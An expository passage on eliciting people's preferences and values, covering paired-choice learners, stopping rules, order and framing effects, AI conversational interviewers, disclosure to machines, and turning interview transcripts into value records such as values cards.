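In practice Ana probably won't toss a coin, because people guess at what they haven't been told. Social scientists run conjoint experiments, in which people judge invented profiles with randomised attributes. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) notes that respondents in every type of conjoint experiment draw inferences about attributes the researchers left out, such as a political candidate's party. Ana might assume that a flat 40 minutes out is on a quiet suburban street and pick it for that reason. The learner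 would attribute her choice to the low rent, and the assistant would start recommending cheap flats on main roads.

Adding features to the list also adds possible explanations for each choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student liked the small classes, not the alphabetical order, but a learner with thousands of features has no reason to prefer either explanation. The researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many sample pairs, then condense those reasons into ten dimensions. In two experiments, participants made 20 choices each, about moral dilemmas or films. A learner restricted to the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random directions in the same data, by 8.1 percentage points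 for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

A short list of features written by a language model can work well on average, but it may leave out what matters to a particular person. In *FaST* (2025), for instance, GPT-4o writes the list from the questions and possible answers alone, without seeing what anyone chose.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also let some participants correct the software's inferences. After each choice, it showed three, such as that the person loves emotional films, and participants could keep or remove each one. For dilemmas, these corrections improved accuracy by another 4.5 points. For films, they made no reliable difference (−0.7 points), yet participants clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included them. So a person's approval of a summary is weak evidence that it predicts well. Approval is also no evidence that the software's list of dimensions is complete, because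 people could only correct inferences about dimensions already on it.

To check for a missing feature, the designer can hold back a few real listings, with photographs and full descriptions, and see whether the learner predicts Ana's choices among them much worse than her choices among invented flats. When she makes a choice to which the learner gave a low probability, the assistant can ask what decided it and add her answer to the list. Handa and colleagues similarly suggest, for future work, adding features when the learner's uncertainty grows. The designer can also ask people what they assumed about noise. Few conjoint studies ask about such assumptions, perhaps because the question could change the choices, but asking after the last pair avoids this.

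### Starting with an interview

Another approach is to interview the person before showing any pairs. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) describes such a system for people looking for a flat to rent. A language model interviews the renter and returns a ranking of features and firm limits such as a maximum rent. The software draws random weights that fit the ranking, uses them to answer five pairs on the renter's behalf, and then shows the renter 25 more pairs.

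It learns through preferential Bayesian optimisation. The software estimates a score for every possible flat, and how uncertain that score is, instead of one fixed weight per feature. This allows a balcony to matter in a small flat but not in a large one. Unlike OPEN, it picks the pair in which the better flat has the highest expected score, because the goal is to find a good flat rather than to learn everything about the renter's tastes. It still shows flats with uncertain scores, since one of them might be excellent.

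Eichelbeck and colleagues tested the system on listings from Madrid. They scored the learner by the share of pairs it put in the right order, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Starting point | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| Weights drawn from the language model's ranking | 0.613 |
| One hand-written set of weights for everyone | 0.605 |
| Weights set directly by the language model | 0.488 |

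Each figure has a margin of error of 0.024. According to the abstract, the interview improved accuracy by 25%, but that figure compares the first row with the last, where the language model set the weights itself and did no better than guessing. The interview made no measurable difference compared with a sensible default. Compressing the twelve features of each flat into six numbers helped more, raising the score from 0.539 to 0.605 with the default weights.

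All the renters were simulated, some by simple formulas and others by language models playing four types of renter, such as a student on a budget. Eichelbeck and colleagues suspect that the default did well because all four types wanted a low rent. Real renters probably vary more, which might make an interview more useful, but this hasn't been tested. Simulated renters can also have their own quirks. *Fragile preferences* examines how the order of options affects language models' choices, including choices between two CVs or two paint colours.

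Firm limits save time because the renter doesn't have to look at flats they would never take. But if Ana tells the interviewer that £1,100 is her maximum, the system is unlikely to show her a quiet flat at £1,150, even if she would gladly take it. A simple precaution is to include one or two flats just outside the stated limits.

A language model can also learn to pick questions without calculating anything about weights. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) took written profiles of people's tastes in films and deleted the details one at a time, starting with the most specific. They then trained a model to ask the question that would restore each missing detail, so it learned to start with genres and work down to directors. This too was tested only with a simulated user, which answered "I don't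 know" whenever the profile didn't contain the answer.

Whatever method picks the questions, it is worth checking that a user's answers affect which question comes next. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) offers a simple measure, which is how often two users get different next questions when they have had the same conversation so far but answer the current question differently. If the next questions never differ, the system is a fixed questionnaire.

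### When to stop

Each answer tends to be worth less than the one before, so eventually another question isn't worth Ana's time. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) presents a stopping rule for surveys about values. VISTA uses patterns learned from other people's answers to describe a person with 32 numbers, plus a measure of how uncertain those numbers are. For every question it hasn't asked yet, it estimates how much the answer would help predict the person's answers to a set of target questions. OPEN instead tries to learn the weights, whether or not they matter for a particular prediction.

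VISTA asks the most useful question, updates its description and repeats. It stops when the value of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first one's value. If that fraction were half, the assistant in the rent-or-commute example would stop after one pair, because the second pair is worth 40% as much as the first.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. On average, VISTA stopped after 8.1 of 131 available questions and kept 93.5% of the accuracy gained from a person's full set of answers. Two questions were enough for 70%. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, kept 42% at best. VISTA did less well on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world. It stopped after about a quarter of the questions and kept 62.5% of the gain, which was statistically no better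 than the standard test's result.

These percentages are shares of a fairly modest gain. In a separate test of the part of VISTA that infers values, accuracy on the World Values Survey was 8.7 points higher with a person's own answers than with a stranger's. Knowing the person helped even less on PrimeX, with every method Xu and colleagues used.

Xu and colleagues tested VISTA by replaying answers that real people had given to the full surveys in their original order, so nobody answered the questions as VISTA selected them. Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiments suggest that question order could matter. For example, people may answer a question about immigration differently if it comes straight after one about religion. Researchers could test this by giving some people the full survey and others VISTA's selection, then comparing the answers to the questions that both groups saw. Xu and colleagues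 also tried VISTA on pairs of food suggestions, but with simulated users.

### When neither flat is better

OPEN makes people choose between A and B. Suppose Ana finds the £950 flat with the 40-minute commute exactly as good as the £1,150 one with the 15-minute commute. That would be very useful to know, because it means 25 minutes are worth about £200 a month to her. But if she has to choose, she picks one more or less at random, and the learner moves the odds to 90:10. She might also want to say that it depends, for instance on how often she will work from home. A model that only adds up weights can't represent that answer.

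*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of giving feedback in a study of 360 people, who were helping software summarise news articles or adjust the colours of photographs. All six had an "I don't know" option. People who had to rank several results without ties chose it more often than people who could rank results as equal, most clearly in the article task. Some people who can't say "equal" seem to say "I don't know" instead, although the two mean different things.

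Only one of the nine learning methods that Ou and colleagues reviewed could represent a tie, and none could represent "I don't know". In their own study, they had to remove both kinds of answer from the learner's input. Their review dates from 2022, so newer methods may do better. Even if the learner can't use these answers, the interface can still offer and count them. If Ana calls a third of the pairs equal, the designer should suspect that the pairs leave out something she cares about.

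People may also want neither option. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes. Each patient answered nine questions that allowed them to turn down both programmes and nine that didn't. When they could refuse, 21.4% refused every time. A survey with only forced choices would have recorded these patients' detailed preferences among programmes they didn't want. In *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China*, though, forced and unforced choices gave much the same weights.

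People can use an opt-out to avoid a hard choice. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* deals with this by asking participants first to pick one of two options, and then to say whether they would take it or have nothing. Ana would first choose between two flats and then say whether she would go to see the one she picked. Her answers would give the learner a comparison and show whether either flat was good enough.

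### Order and wording

People are slightly more likely to pick the first item in a list. In *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions*, people chose the top item as best in 34% of 15,129 choices and the bottom item in 31%. People can also favor the later option. In an experiment in *Human–AI collaboration*, people who chose between two AI agents before filling in a questionnaire tended to pick the second one they had seen, while those who chose after the questionnaire tended to pick the first.

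A bias of this size does little harm if the order is random. But if a language model always describes the cheaper flat first, the learner will record a habit of picking the first option as a preference for low rent. *Danish value sets for the EORTC QLU-C10D utility instrument* randomises which option appears as A and which as B. Software can do the same, and can also repeat one or two pairs later in the opposite order to see how often Ana's answer follows the position instead of the flat.

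The order of features within a description seems to matter less. *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment* compared versions that listed either health or wellbeing first. Only 4 of 78 weights differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as chance would produce. However, a further analysis of the combined data suggested some real shifts. The designer can still vary the order between people, as long as each person sees the same order throughout.

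The wording of a trade-off is harder to control, because the same amount can sound large or small. An extra £200 a month is £2,400 a year, and 20 more minutes each way is about 150 hours a year for someone who commutes 225 days. In *You've Been Framed*, Quaife and Chiandet (2025) designed a choice experiment to test for this kind of effect. They described the effectiveness of contraceptives in positive or negative terms, and over one year or three. The numbers were equivalent, so any difference in people's choices would come from the wording. A flat-hunting assistant could run the same test by giving some renters monthly figures and others yearly ones, then comparing the weights. If the weights differ, the assistant should show both figures.

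A language model that writes each question afresh can also add details that the learner doesn't take into account. In OPEN, GPT-4 had to invent two articles for every pair, each with a title and a one-sentence description. If the article about science sounds cheerful and the one about politics sounds grim, a reader may choose the cheerful one, and the learner will attribute the choice to science. Similarly, a question about flats might describe one studio as "charming" and the other as "compact". To check for this effect, the designer can have the model write two versions of the same pair, show them to different people and see whether their choices differ. For flats, a simpler solution is to let the model write the introduction to the question and have a fixed template fill in the rent, the commute and the noise level.

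## Asking through conversation: how an AI interviewer probes and what people tell it

With the pairs of listings, Ana could only be asked about features that somebody had already put on a list. An AI interviewer can ask what she disliked about her last flat and follow up on whatever she mentions. Each such interview used to require a trained person. Now Anthropic has used its language model Claude to interview more than 80,000 people in 159 countries about how they use AI, as Guillaud notes in *Qui pose la question ?* (2026). What people say in these interviews depends on how the model words its follow-up questions and on how they feel about confiding in a machine.

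### Building the interviewer

An AI interviewer can be an ordinary language model with a page or two of written instructions. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) published their instructions and software in *Conversations at Scale*. Each time the person replies, the software sends the model the instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next question. Other designs have several models check one another's work, but this makes people wait, typically for six seconds in one such system.

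The instructions include a topic guide, an outline of what to cover. For interviews about what makes life meaningful, Geiecke and Jaravel fixed the opening question and let the model choose up to around 30 more. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, used a tighter guide for interviews about migration policy in Germany. It had five questions, moving from the person's general opinion to the measures they would like to see, and an invitation to add anything else. The model was instructed to cover all of them, but to follow up on whatever the person brought up before returning to the list.

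Geiecke and Jaravel tell the model to probe by asking for particular events instead of generalities, finding out where a view comes from, and trying another angle if the person can't answer. The model must never suggest possible answers, "not even a broad theme". One version of the German instructions describes four kinds of probe. The examples here are for Ana.

| Probe | What it asks for | Example |
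| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarifying | The meaning of a vague or very short answer | "You said the flat was difficult. What do you mean by that?" |
| Narrative | An account of a particular event | "Can you tell me about the week you decided to move?" |
| Experience | A concrete example from daily life | "Can you describe a typical evening there?" |
| Explanatory | The person's own reasoning | "Why do you think you chose that flat?" |

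An AI interviewer needs a limit on follow-up questions because it can always ask another. The same German instructions tell the model to consider three things after each answer: whether the person has fully answered, whether more detail would be useful, and whether it has already asked too much about the topic. They also cap the interview at ten minutes. OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026) describes a survey about jobs that opened with a conversation and then moved to multiple-choice questions. If someone picked "other", the model could ask only a fixed number of follow-ups. People could also type SKIP to pass over a question or STOP to leave the conversation.

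The model can only write text, so Geiecke and Jaravel have it end the interview by writing the code "x7y8" when it has covered the outline or the person wants to stop. When the software finds the code in a message, it shows a goodbye message instead and closes the chat. Another code ends the chat if the person writes something illegal or unethical. In the interviews about meaning in life, a third code flagged answers that might indicate depression, and the software then showed links to mental health services.

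Instructions that work for one model may fail with the next. Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5, which came out shortly before their fieldwork, but it asked so many probes that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. Geiecke and Jaravel also used GPT-4o, and found that it often asked more than one question per message despite instructions to ask only one. It is unclear how much detail the instructions need. Some of the sociologists who graded Geiecke and Jaravel's interviews preferred a version with minimal instructions because it seemed less prescriptive. Wuttke and colleagues tried both short and long instructions, but have not reported how the two compared.

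### Neutral and leading probes

Suppose Ana says her last flat was a bit loud. A neutral probe would be "What was that like?" She might describe a winter of bad sleep, or say she got used to the noise from the bar and now misses it. A leading probe would be "That must have been awful. Is quiet your top priority now?" This attributes to her a feeling and a ranking she hasn't expressed, and she has to contradict the interviewer to correct them.

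Under the German instructions, the model may similarly ask what people think of the law on skilled immigration, but it may not add that the law is important for the economy. It also may not praise an answer by calling it an important thought, and may respond only with "I understand" or "Thank you". Someone who gets praise for one sort of answer can guess what the interviewer would like to hear next.

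A paraphrase can be leading too. Suppose Ana says, "I suppose I'd pay a bit more for somewhere quieter." The interviewer replies, "So quiet matters more to you than rent. What else are you looking for?" Ana didn't say that, and by "a bit more" she may have meant £30 a month. But the interviewer has already asked another question, so she answers it without correcting the paraphrase. Anyone who reads the transcript later will see a clear ranking that Ana seems to have accepted. It is safer for the interviewer to repeat her words and ask about the vague part: "You'd pay a bit more. How much is a bit?"

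Paraphrases do help to catch misunderstandings. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best speech recognition gets about 5% of English words wrong, but that live transcription averages about 11%. At that rate, if someone speaks 600 words in an interview, the transcript will get about 65 of them wrong. It therefore seems sensible that the longer German instructions tell the model to repeat key points now and then to check that it has understood.

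Published transcripts show how easily respondents adopt an interviewer's words. In one of OpenResearch's interviews, a food-delivery driver said that low tips and long waits were stressful. The interviewer asked whether the work felt "manageable, overwhelming, or something in between". The driver replied that some weeks were overwhelming but most of the time it was manageable. The driver may well have felt overwhelmed, and went on to describe being unable to afford food, but a researcher counting how often gig workers call themselves overwhelmed should leave this answer out, because the interviewer introduced the word.

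An AI interviewer can also record an answer that the person didn't give. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asked people whether they were "somewhat liberal" or "very liberal". When someone just said "liberal", an early version recorded "somewhat liberal" and moved on. The researchers changed it to ask which of the two the person meant.

Even people who know to avoid leading questions can write one. When Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed Americans about inflation, their opening question said that some people blamed the energy crisis, supply chains and labour shortages, and asked whether the person agreed or held the Biden administration mainly responsible. The question included three reasons to excuse the administration but none to blame it. Geiecke and Jaravel later listed supply chains and the energy crisis among the explanations they drew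 from the interviews. People may already have had these in mind, since the news had covered both for years, but the interviews can't show whether they did.

### What follow-up questions bring out

To test what an interview adds, Geiecke and Jaravel recruited 466 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity, income and politics. They randomly assigned some to a typed AI interview about what makes life meaningful. The others typed answers to fixed, open questions on the same three topics. The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average, compared with 190 in the other group. Interviewed participants also rated their answers slightly higher for how well they captured what gave them a sense of meaning (3.58 out of 4, compared with 3.45).

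The extra questions brought out some things people otherwise left out. Work came up as a major source of meaning in 31% of the AI interviews and 22% of the typed answers. The interviews also turned up answers that a questionnaire might not have listed as options. For example, people mentioned their pets as often as their religion (17% each).

Afterwards, 52% of the interviewed group said they could clearly identify what gave their lives meaning, compared with 41% of those who had filled in boxes. Because people were assigned at random, the interview must have caused most of this difference. It may have helped them find words for something they already knew, or made them surer of whatever they happened to talk about for twenty minutes. People would report more clarity in either case, so the result doesn't settle whether a conversation uncovers a preference or helps to form one.

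Geiecke and Jaravel also asked two sociology PhD students to compare 20 AI interviews with 20 sets of typed answers, in pairs. The students found the interview more informative in 75% of their judgments and the typed answers more informative in 2.5%, a single case. The researchers had paired the texts in order of length, starting with the longest interview and the longest typed answer. The interviews were still usually more than twice as long, so the students may have been rewarding length, and the one typed answer they preferred was the longest of the 20.

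### How experts grade the interviewers

In a separate exercise, sociology PhD students graded 20 of Geiecke and Jaravel's AI interviews on a scale from 1, for the worst human expert, to 5, for the best. The average was 2.95, so they thought the model did about as well as an average expert would have done in a typed chat. None of the interviews got a 5. The graders had to imagine the human expert, and they often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.41 between two graders' marks for the same interview.

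Geiecke and Jaravel later added human interviewers, who were PhD students or recent graduates. Eight graders read transcripts of four kinds of interview without being told which was which. They marked each interview twice, once against what a top expert could have done by typing and once against what one could have done in person.

| Interviewer | Mark compared with an expert typing | Mark compared with an expert in person |
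| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, in person | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, typing | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, typing | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from 15 to 17 marks and has a standard error of about 0.3, so chance could easily explain both the AI's lead over humans in typed interviews and the gap between the AI's spoken interviews and the humans' in-person ones. The humans' poor results when typing do stand out, so comparing an AI chat with a human conversation partly measures the difference between typing and talking.

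These marks measure the quality of the questions and the depth of the transcript, but not whether the answers were true or predict anything. On prediction, Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland in which an AI interviewed people about why they did or didn't own shares. What people said in the interview predicted choices they made in a survey months later, which suggests that they meant what they said.

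### A better picture and a preference for the form

Wuttke and colleagues compared the AI interview with an ordinary survey on the same subject. Each person talked to the AI about migration, then answered many standard questions from the German election study. The researchers assigned 1,039 people to a spoken interview, a typed one or a choice between the two. They analysed the 571 who completed an interview and whose answers they could match to the survey.

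The conversations revealed differences that the survey scores did not show. Supporters of two German parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, gave fairly similar answers on an 11-point scale from easing immigration to restricting it (5.2 and about 6.5). But social cohesion made up 19% of what Social Democrat supporters talked about and only 9% of what Free Democrat supporters did. A party trying to win over either group would find this difference more useful than the scores. Wuttke and colleagues present these contrasts as illustrations, since their sample came from online panels and doesn't represent German voters.

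A large majority said the conversation had captured their individual views much better than the survey had, and they found it more motivating. Yet many of them said they would prefer the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their interviews.

Effort probably explains much of this. People who typed began to write shorter answers after about the tenth turn, while people who spoke their answers tired much less. Someone can think that written answers represent them better than ticked boxes and still not want to write more of them. The order may also have mattered. Everyone did the interview first, so they had already thought the subject through before the survey, which may have made ticking boxes feel easier.

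People who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the conversation, but only 97 of the 346 people who could choose picked voice, while 249 picked typing. Those who had to speak were the most likely to drop out, so the favourable ratings come from people who finished. OpenResearch found a similar spread of tastes when it asked people what a survey chat should be like. About 46% wanted it to be closer to texting a person, 24% closer to filling in a form, and 30% halfway between.

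The obvious solution for Ana's assistant is to let her choose and keep the conversation short. Ten turns would be a reasonable limit for a typed interview. The assistant could also use a form for facts such as her budget and moving date, and save open questions for what she liked and disliked about the places she has lived.

### More words and more information

People who speak say much more than people who type. In the German study, spoken interviews averaged 609 words and typed ones 300, even though the spoken ones took less time (about 8 minutes compared with 11 or 12). The two versions used different models and software, so the difference isn't purely due to speech, but speaking is plainly faster than typing.

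Spoken answers are longer than typed ones but cover fewer topics per word. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews in which people spoke, typed or could do either. Spoken answers had 236% more words than typed ones but only 28% more thematic codes, which are labels for the topics that come up. At those rates, if a typed interview had 300 words and ten topics, the spoken version would have about 1,000 words and 13 topics, or about 78 words per topic instead of 30.

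One would expect this of speech. Ana might type, "Bar downstairs, couldn't sleep, would pay £50 more for quiet." If she spoke instead, she could easily take a hundred words to give the same three facts, with a digression about karaoke night. The digression might tell an architect something about late-night noise, but it wouldn't change which flats the assistant shows her.

A count of topics is a better measure than a count of words, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as a deeply held conviction. People who talk for longer also have more chances to mention things they don't care about. And more topics don't necessarily lead to better predictions, as Deng and colleagues' interviews about windows showed.

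Follow-ups that adapt to the answers may not add much content either. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which a language model wrote tailored follow-up questions for some people, while others got the same follow-ups whatever they said. The tailored questions made people more satisfied with the interview but didn't make their answers richer on the researchers' measures. A designer on a tight budget could get much of the benefit by asking everyone "Can you give me an example?"

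OpenResearch's interviews suggest that tailored probes are most useful when people misunderstand what a question covers. Several people who had reported one job later mentioned cleaning, market stalls or paid work as a brand ambassador, which they hadn't thought of as jobs. Another participant styled relatives' hair and charged them depending on "if they have it or not". A form that asked how many jobs people had would have missed this work. OpenResearch doesn't report how often people left out such work, so we can't tell how much including it would change an employment figure.

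A designer can test whether longer answers contain more information by cutting the spoken transcripts to the length of the typed ones and checking whether predictions of held-out choices get worse. If they don't, the extra words added nothing that helped predict those choices. Geiecke and Jaravel could similarly have had interviews graded in pairs of equal length to test whether the experts preferred the interviews for their content rather than their length.

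### Admitting things to a machine

Before language models, researchers noticed that people admitted more to a computer than to a person. In telephone surveys of this kind, a recorded voice read the questions and people answered by pressing keys. Tirumala and colleagues cite studies from 1999 to 2008 which suggest that people are more forthcoming about sensitive subjects, such as sexual behaviour, when no human is asking. The usual explanation is that a recording provokes less social desirability bias.

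Leybzon and colleagues cite a study in which 24% of people broke off a recorded interview, compared with 2% for interviews with a human. If the people with the most to hide are also the most likely to hang up, the two methods end up with different groups of people, which makes their answers hard to compare.

Recent evidence that a human interviewer makes a difference comes from the British Skills and Employment Survey, which has asked people about their working lives every five years or so since the 1980s. Interviewers visit people in person, but in 2024 the researchers also ran a parallel survey online. Guillaud, quoting a column by Sarah O'Connor in the *Financial Times*, reports that 14% of people said they were dissatisfied with their job when asked face to face and 23% when asked online. Francis Green, an emeritus professor at University College London who worked on the study, attributes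 the gap to the same bias.

Neither version used AI, so the result doesn't show how people would answer a language model. The people who answered online may also have been less happy at work to begin with. But the gap is large enough to reverse a trend. Face-to-face interviews had put dissatisfaction at 17% in 2012, so by that method it fell three points over twelve years. If the researchers had switched to the online survey in 2024 and dropped the visits, they would have reported a rise of six points. An organisation that replaces its human interviewers with AI could make the same mistake unless it runs both methods side by side for a while.

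A language model may affect people differently from a recording because it can respond to an answer, express sympathy and remember what the person said five minutes ago. The more an interviewer does these things, the more people may treat it as someone whose opinion matters. Tirumala and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rhim and colleagues that fits this idea. People disclosed more about themselves to a more conversational chatbot, but their answers also showed slightly more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

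### What people say about talking to AI

Most evidence on how candid people are with language models comes from asking them how they felt. Geiecke and Jaravel asked participants in three sets of AI interviews whether they would prefer an AI or a human for the next one.

| Interview | People | AI | Human | Don't mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning in life, typed, United States | 211 | 43% | 19% | 38% |
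| Voting in a snap election, typed, France | 422 | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| Causes of inflation, spoken, United States | 389 | 54% | 8% | 38% |

Those who preferred the AI often said it didn't judge them, and one wrote, "I felt like I could be more truthful." Participants in the pilot study for *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) gave the same reason for finding it easier to talk about racism and discrimination. But everyone in the table had just completed an AI interview and was comparing it with an imagined human one. People who dislike talking to machines are also less likely to sign up for such a study or finish it.

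In the telephone survey by Leybzon and colleagues, many people who answered the call did not finish the interview. VKL Research, which built the AI caller, ran the survey with the polling firm SSRS on 104 members of a representative American panel. The questions had fixed wording, and some were about crime and personal finances. In the second and better of two rounds, 70 people answered. The caller said it was an AI, and 29 of them hung up during the introduction. Another 11 quit later, and 30 finished.

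Human interviewers then called back and reached 24 people who had answered at least one question. Most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human, and six said they were more comfortable. Nobody had said they were more comfortable with the AI after the first round, which used a clumsier version. Six people is very few, and the interviewers didn't ask those who had hung up on the AI. The true number may be higher, though, because it can be awkward to tell a human interviewer that you would rather have talked to a machine.

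Nesta, a British innovation agency, has tried AI interviewers with vulnerable groups. According to Guillaud, its first trials got brief and shallow answers. Later trials let people send voice messages, and some participants found the AI "less judging" and said it was easier to share their experiences without looking someone in the eye. Mallory Durran of Nesta says that people who could answer in their own language gave much richer information than they had in person. Others were sceptical of AI and kept their answers short. Guillaud gives no sample sizes or counts, so it is unclear how common either reaction was.

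### Comfort and disclosure

Feeling comfortable and revealing more are different outcomes, and one can change without the other. Ana may feel relaxed with a chatbot and still not mention that she fell behind on her rent last year, or she may feel nervous with a human interviewer and admit it anyway. In Valli's study, people who spoke and people who typed rated their willingness to open up about equally, but these ratings reflect their own impressions of how open they were.

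Measuring disclosure takes a different design, such as randomly assigning 1,200 renters to a human caller, an AI caller or a web form and asking all of them whether they paid their rent late in the past year. Suppose 15% say yes to the human, 21% to the AI and 22% on the form. The AI then got more admissions than the human, but no more than the form. If the landlords' records show that 25% paid late, all three methods missed some late payers, and the AI missed fewer than the human.

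The records matter because more admissions don't always mean more honest answers. Leybzon and colleagues noticed a couple of people giving the same reply to a series of questions without hearing each one in full. They suspect, though they couldn't test it, that people feel freer to do this when no human is on the line. Someone who says yes to everything will seem very candid. Without records, a researcher can at least include a few questions that almost nobody should answer yes to.

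The web form in this design also matters, because both the older studies and the British survey suggest that removing the human helps. If so, a form may work as well as an AI interviewer for getting a plain admission, and the AI's advantage would be in getting the story behind it. The answers to Geiecke and Jaravel's preference questions, like those from Nesta's trials, can't separate the effect of removing the human from the effect of using an AI interviewer.

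### Reasons to tell a machine less

Some people worry about where their words will end up. In Valli's study, 55% said they would rather type than speak, citing comfort and privacy. A voice can identify the speaker, which typed text usually doesn't, and people nearby can overhear it. Wuttke and colleagues kept transcripts but no recordings, yet their consent form still had to say that several outside companies would process the data, possibly outside the European Union. Some of OpenResearch's participants wanted to know how anyone would analyse what they had written. An interviewer that explains at the start how answers will be handled may lose a few people, but those who stay have less reason to hold back.

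A human-like voice could undo part of the benefit of having no human present by bringing back the feeling of talking to someone who might disapprove, as Rhim and colleagues' result with chatbots suggests. Wuttke and colleagues, for example, told their voice interviewer to use pauses and fillers such as "um" and to match the respondent's speaking speed, which probably makes conversation easier but could also have this effect. None of these studies compared a natural voice with a plainly mechanical one on a sensitive question.

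Sympathy can also put people off. In an earlier OpenResearch survey about stress, the model responded to people's answers with brief words of understanding. Many liked this, but about 21% found it at least somewhat "creepy". A neutral "thank you" avoids that problem, though it may seem cold to someone who has just described losing a job.

Distrust of AI also affects who takes part. About 79% of people agreed to try OpenResearch's conversation about stress, compared with 66% (1,396 of 2,120) in the later survey about work. OpenResearch suggests several reasons for the drop, including a duller subject, earlier experience with the format and growing public unease about AI. The third of the sample who never talked to the model may view work differently from those who did. A survey that offered only an AI interviewer would have lost them, so OpenResearch plans to keep offering the ordinary version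 as an alternative.

People can also have a chatbot write their answers. Some participants in Nesta's early trials used ChatGPT to find the "right" ones. Geiecke and Jaravel suspected some of their respondents of doing the same and tried to remove them, but warn that such answers are getting harder to detect. Wuttke and colleagues told people not to use AI tools and checked whether they had. A chatbot's answer to "what makes your life meaningful?" will be fluent and full of plausible themes, so it would score well on word counts and topic counts even though it reveals nothing about the person.

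Asking people to speak makes it harder for them to use a chatbot's answer, because they would have to read it aloud. Geiecke and Jaravel recommend finding respondents who have more reason to take part than a payment for finishing quickly. Ana has such a reason, because if she lets a chatbot describe her ideal flat, she will spend her Saturdays looking at the wrong places.

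## Turning a conversation into a record of someone's values

When Ana's interview ends, her assistant has a transcript of several hundred words about a bar, a winter of bad sleep and a rent budget she might stretch. A language model can predict choices directly from such a transcript, as GPT-4 did in the GATE experiments. But a transcript is hard to compare with another renter's, and Ana is unlikely to reread hers to check whether the assistant understood her. It may also contain conflicting remarks, as when Ana says early on that she can't live above a bar again and ten minutes later that she misses the company. To make a record, somebody has to decide which remarks to keep and in what form.

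| Form of record | Ana's entry | What it keeps | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codes | Noise, rent | Topics that a researcher can count across many people | Reasons, and how much each topic matters |
| Scale scores | Importance of quiet: 6 out of 7 | Strength, in a form that allows comparison | Reasons and conditions |
| Written rules | No flats above a bar | An instruction that software can follow | Exceptions she didn't think of |
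| Summary | Noise has ruined her sleep before, so she would pay a bit more for quiet | Reasons and hedges | Whatever the writer left out, which a reader can't see |
| Values card | Look for places where she can rest and still run into people she knows | What she looks for when she chooses, and why | Practical limits such as rent, and how she would trade one value against another |

A designer can limit the damage by also storing the transcript and linking each entry in the record to the words it came from. But with thousands of transcripts, most people will read only the records.

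### From a slogan to a values card

The values card is the least familiar of these forms. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed it to let the public help decide how a chatbot should behave. They were dissatisfied with an earlier exercise in which people voted on statements such as "The AI should be fun", because two people can vote for the same statement but mean different things.

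They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion that someone uses in making choices and that isn't merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you will check that it is open, and you may also look for somewhere that suits an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because you care about it beyond picking a restaurant. A card lists several such criteria that a person tends to use together. Three people who all say they value honesty might have different cards, one about matching claims to the evidence, another about avoiding misunderstandings and another about speaking from the heart.

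Few people describe their values like this unprompted, so GPT-4 interviews them:

1. The participant picks a question that someone might put to ChatGPT and writes what the answer should take into account. The study offered three: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons that the January 6 rioters used.
2. The chatbot usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they have in mind. If they reply with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
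3. If they can't answer, it can ask about a time when they lived by this value, or about somebody they admire for it.
4. The chatbot checks that the things the participant looks for matter to them for their own sake.
5. A separate prompt turns the list into a card, with a title, a short instruction to ChatGPT and a few things to look out for. The participant can ask for changes.

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one of these conversations in full. The participant first answered that abortion would be murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot asked for a personal experience, and the participant quoted a commandment. When it asked again, the participant recalled thinking they were pregnant in college, and said they would have had an abortion because they were more concerned about themselves. In response to further questions, they described how scared they had been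 and said that they now try to think of how others would feel, and that they turn to the Bible when they don't know what to do.

The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence". According to the card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs and look out for, among other things, "feelings of loyalty and blessing". The participant had never mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card omitted their point about thinking of other people's feelings.

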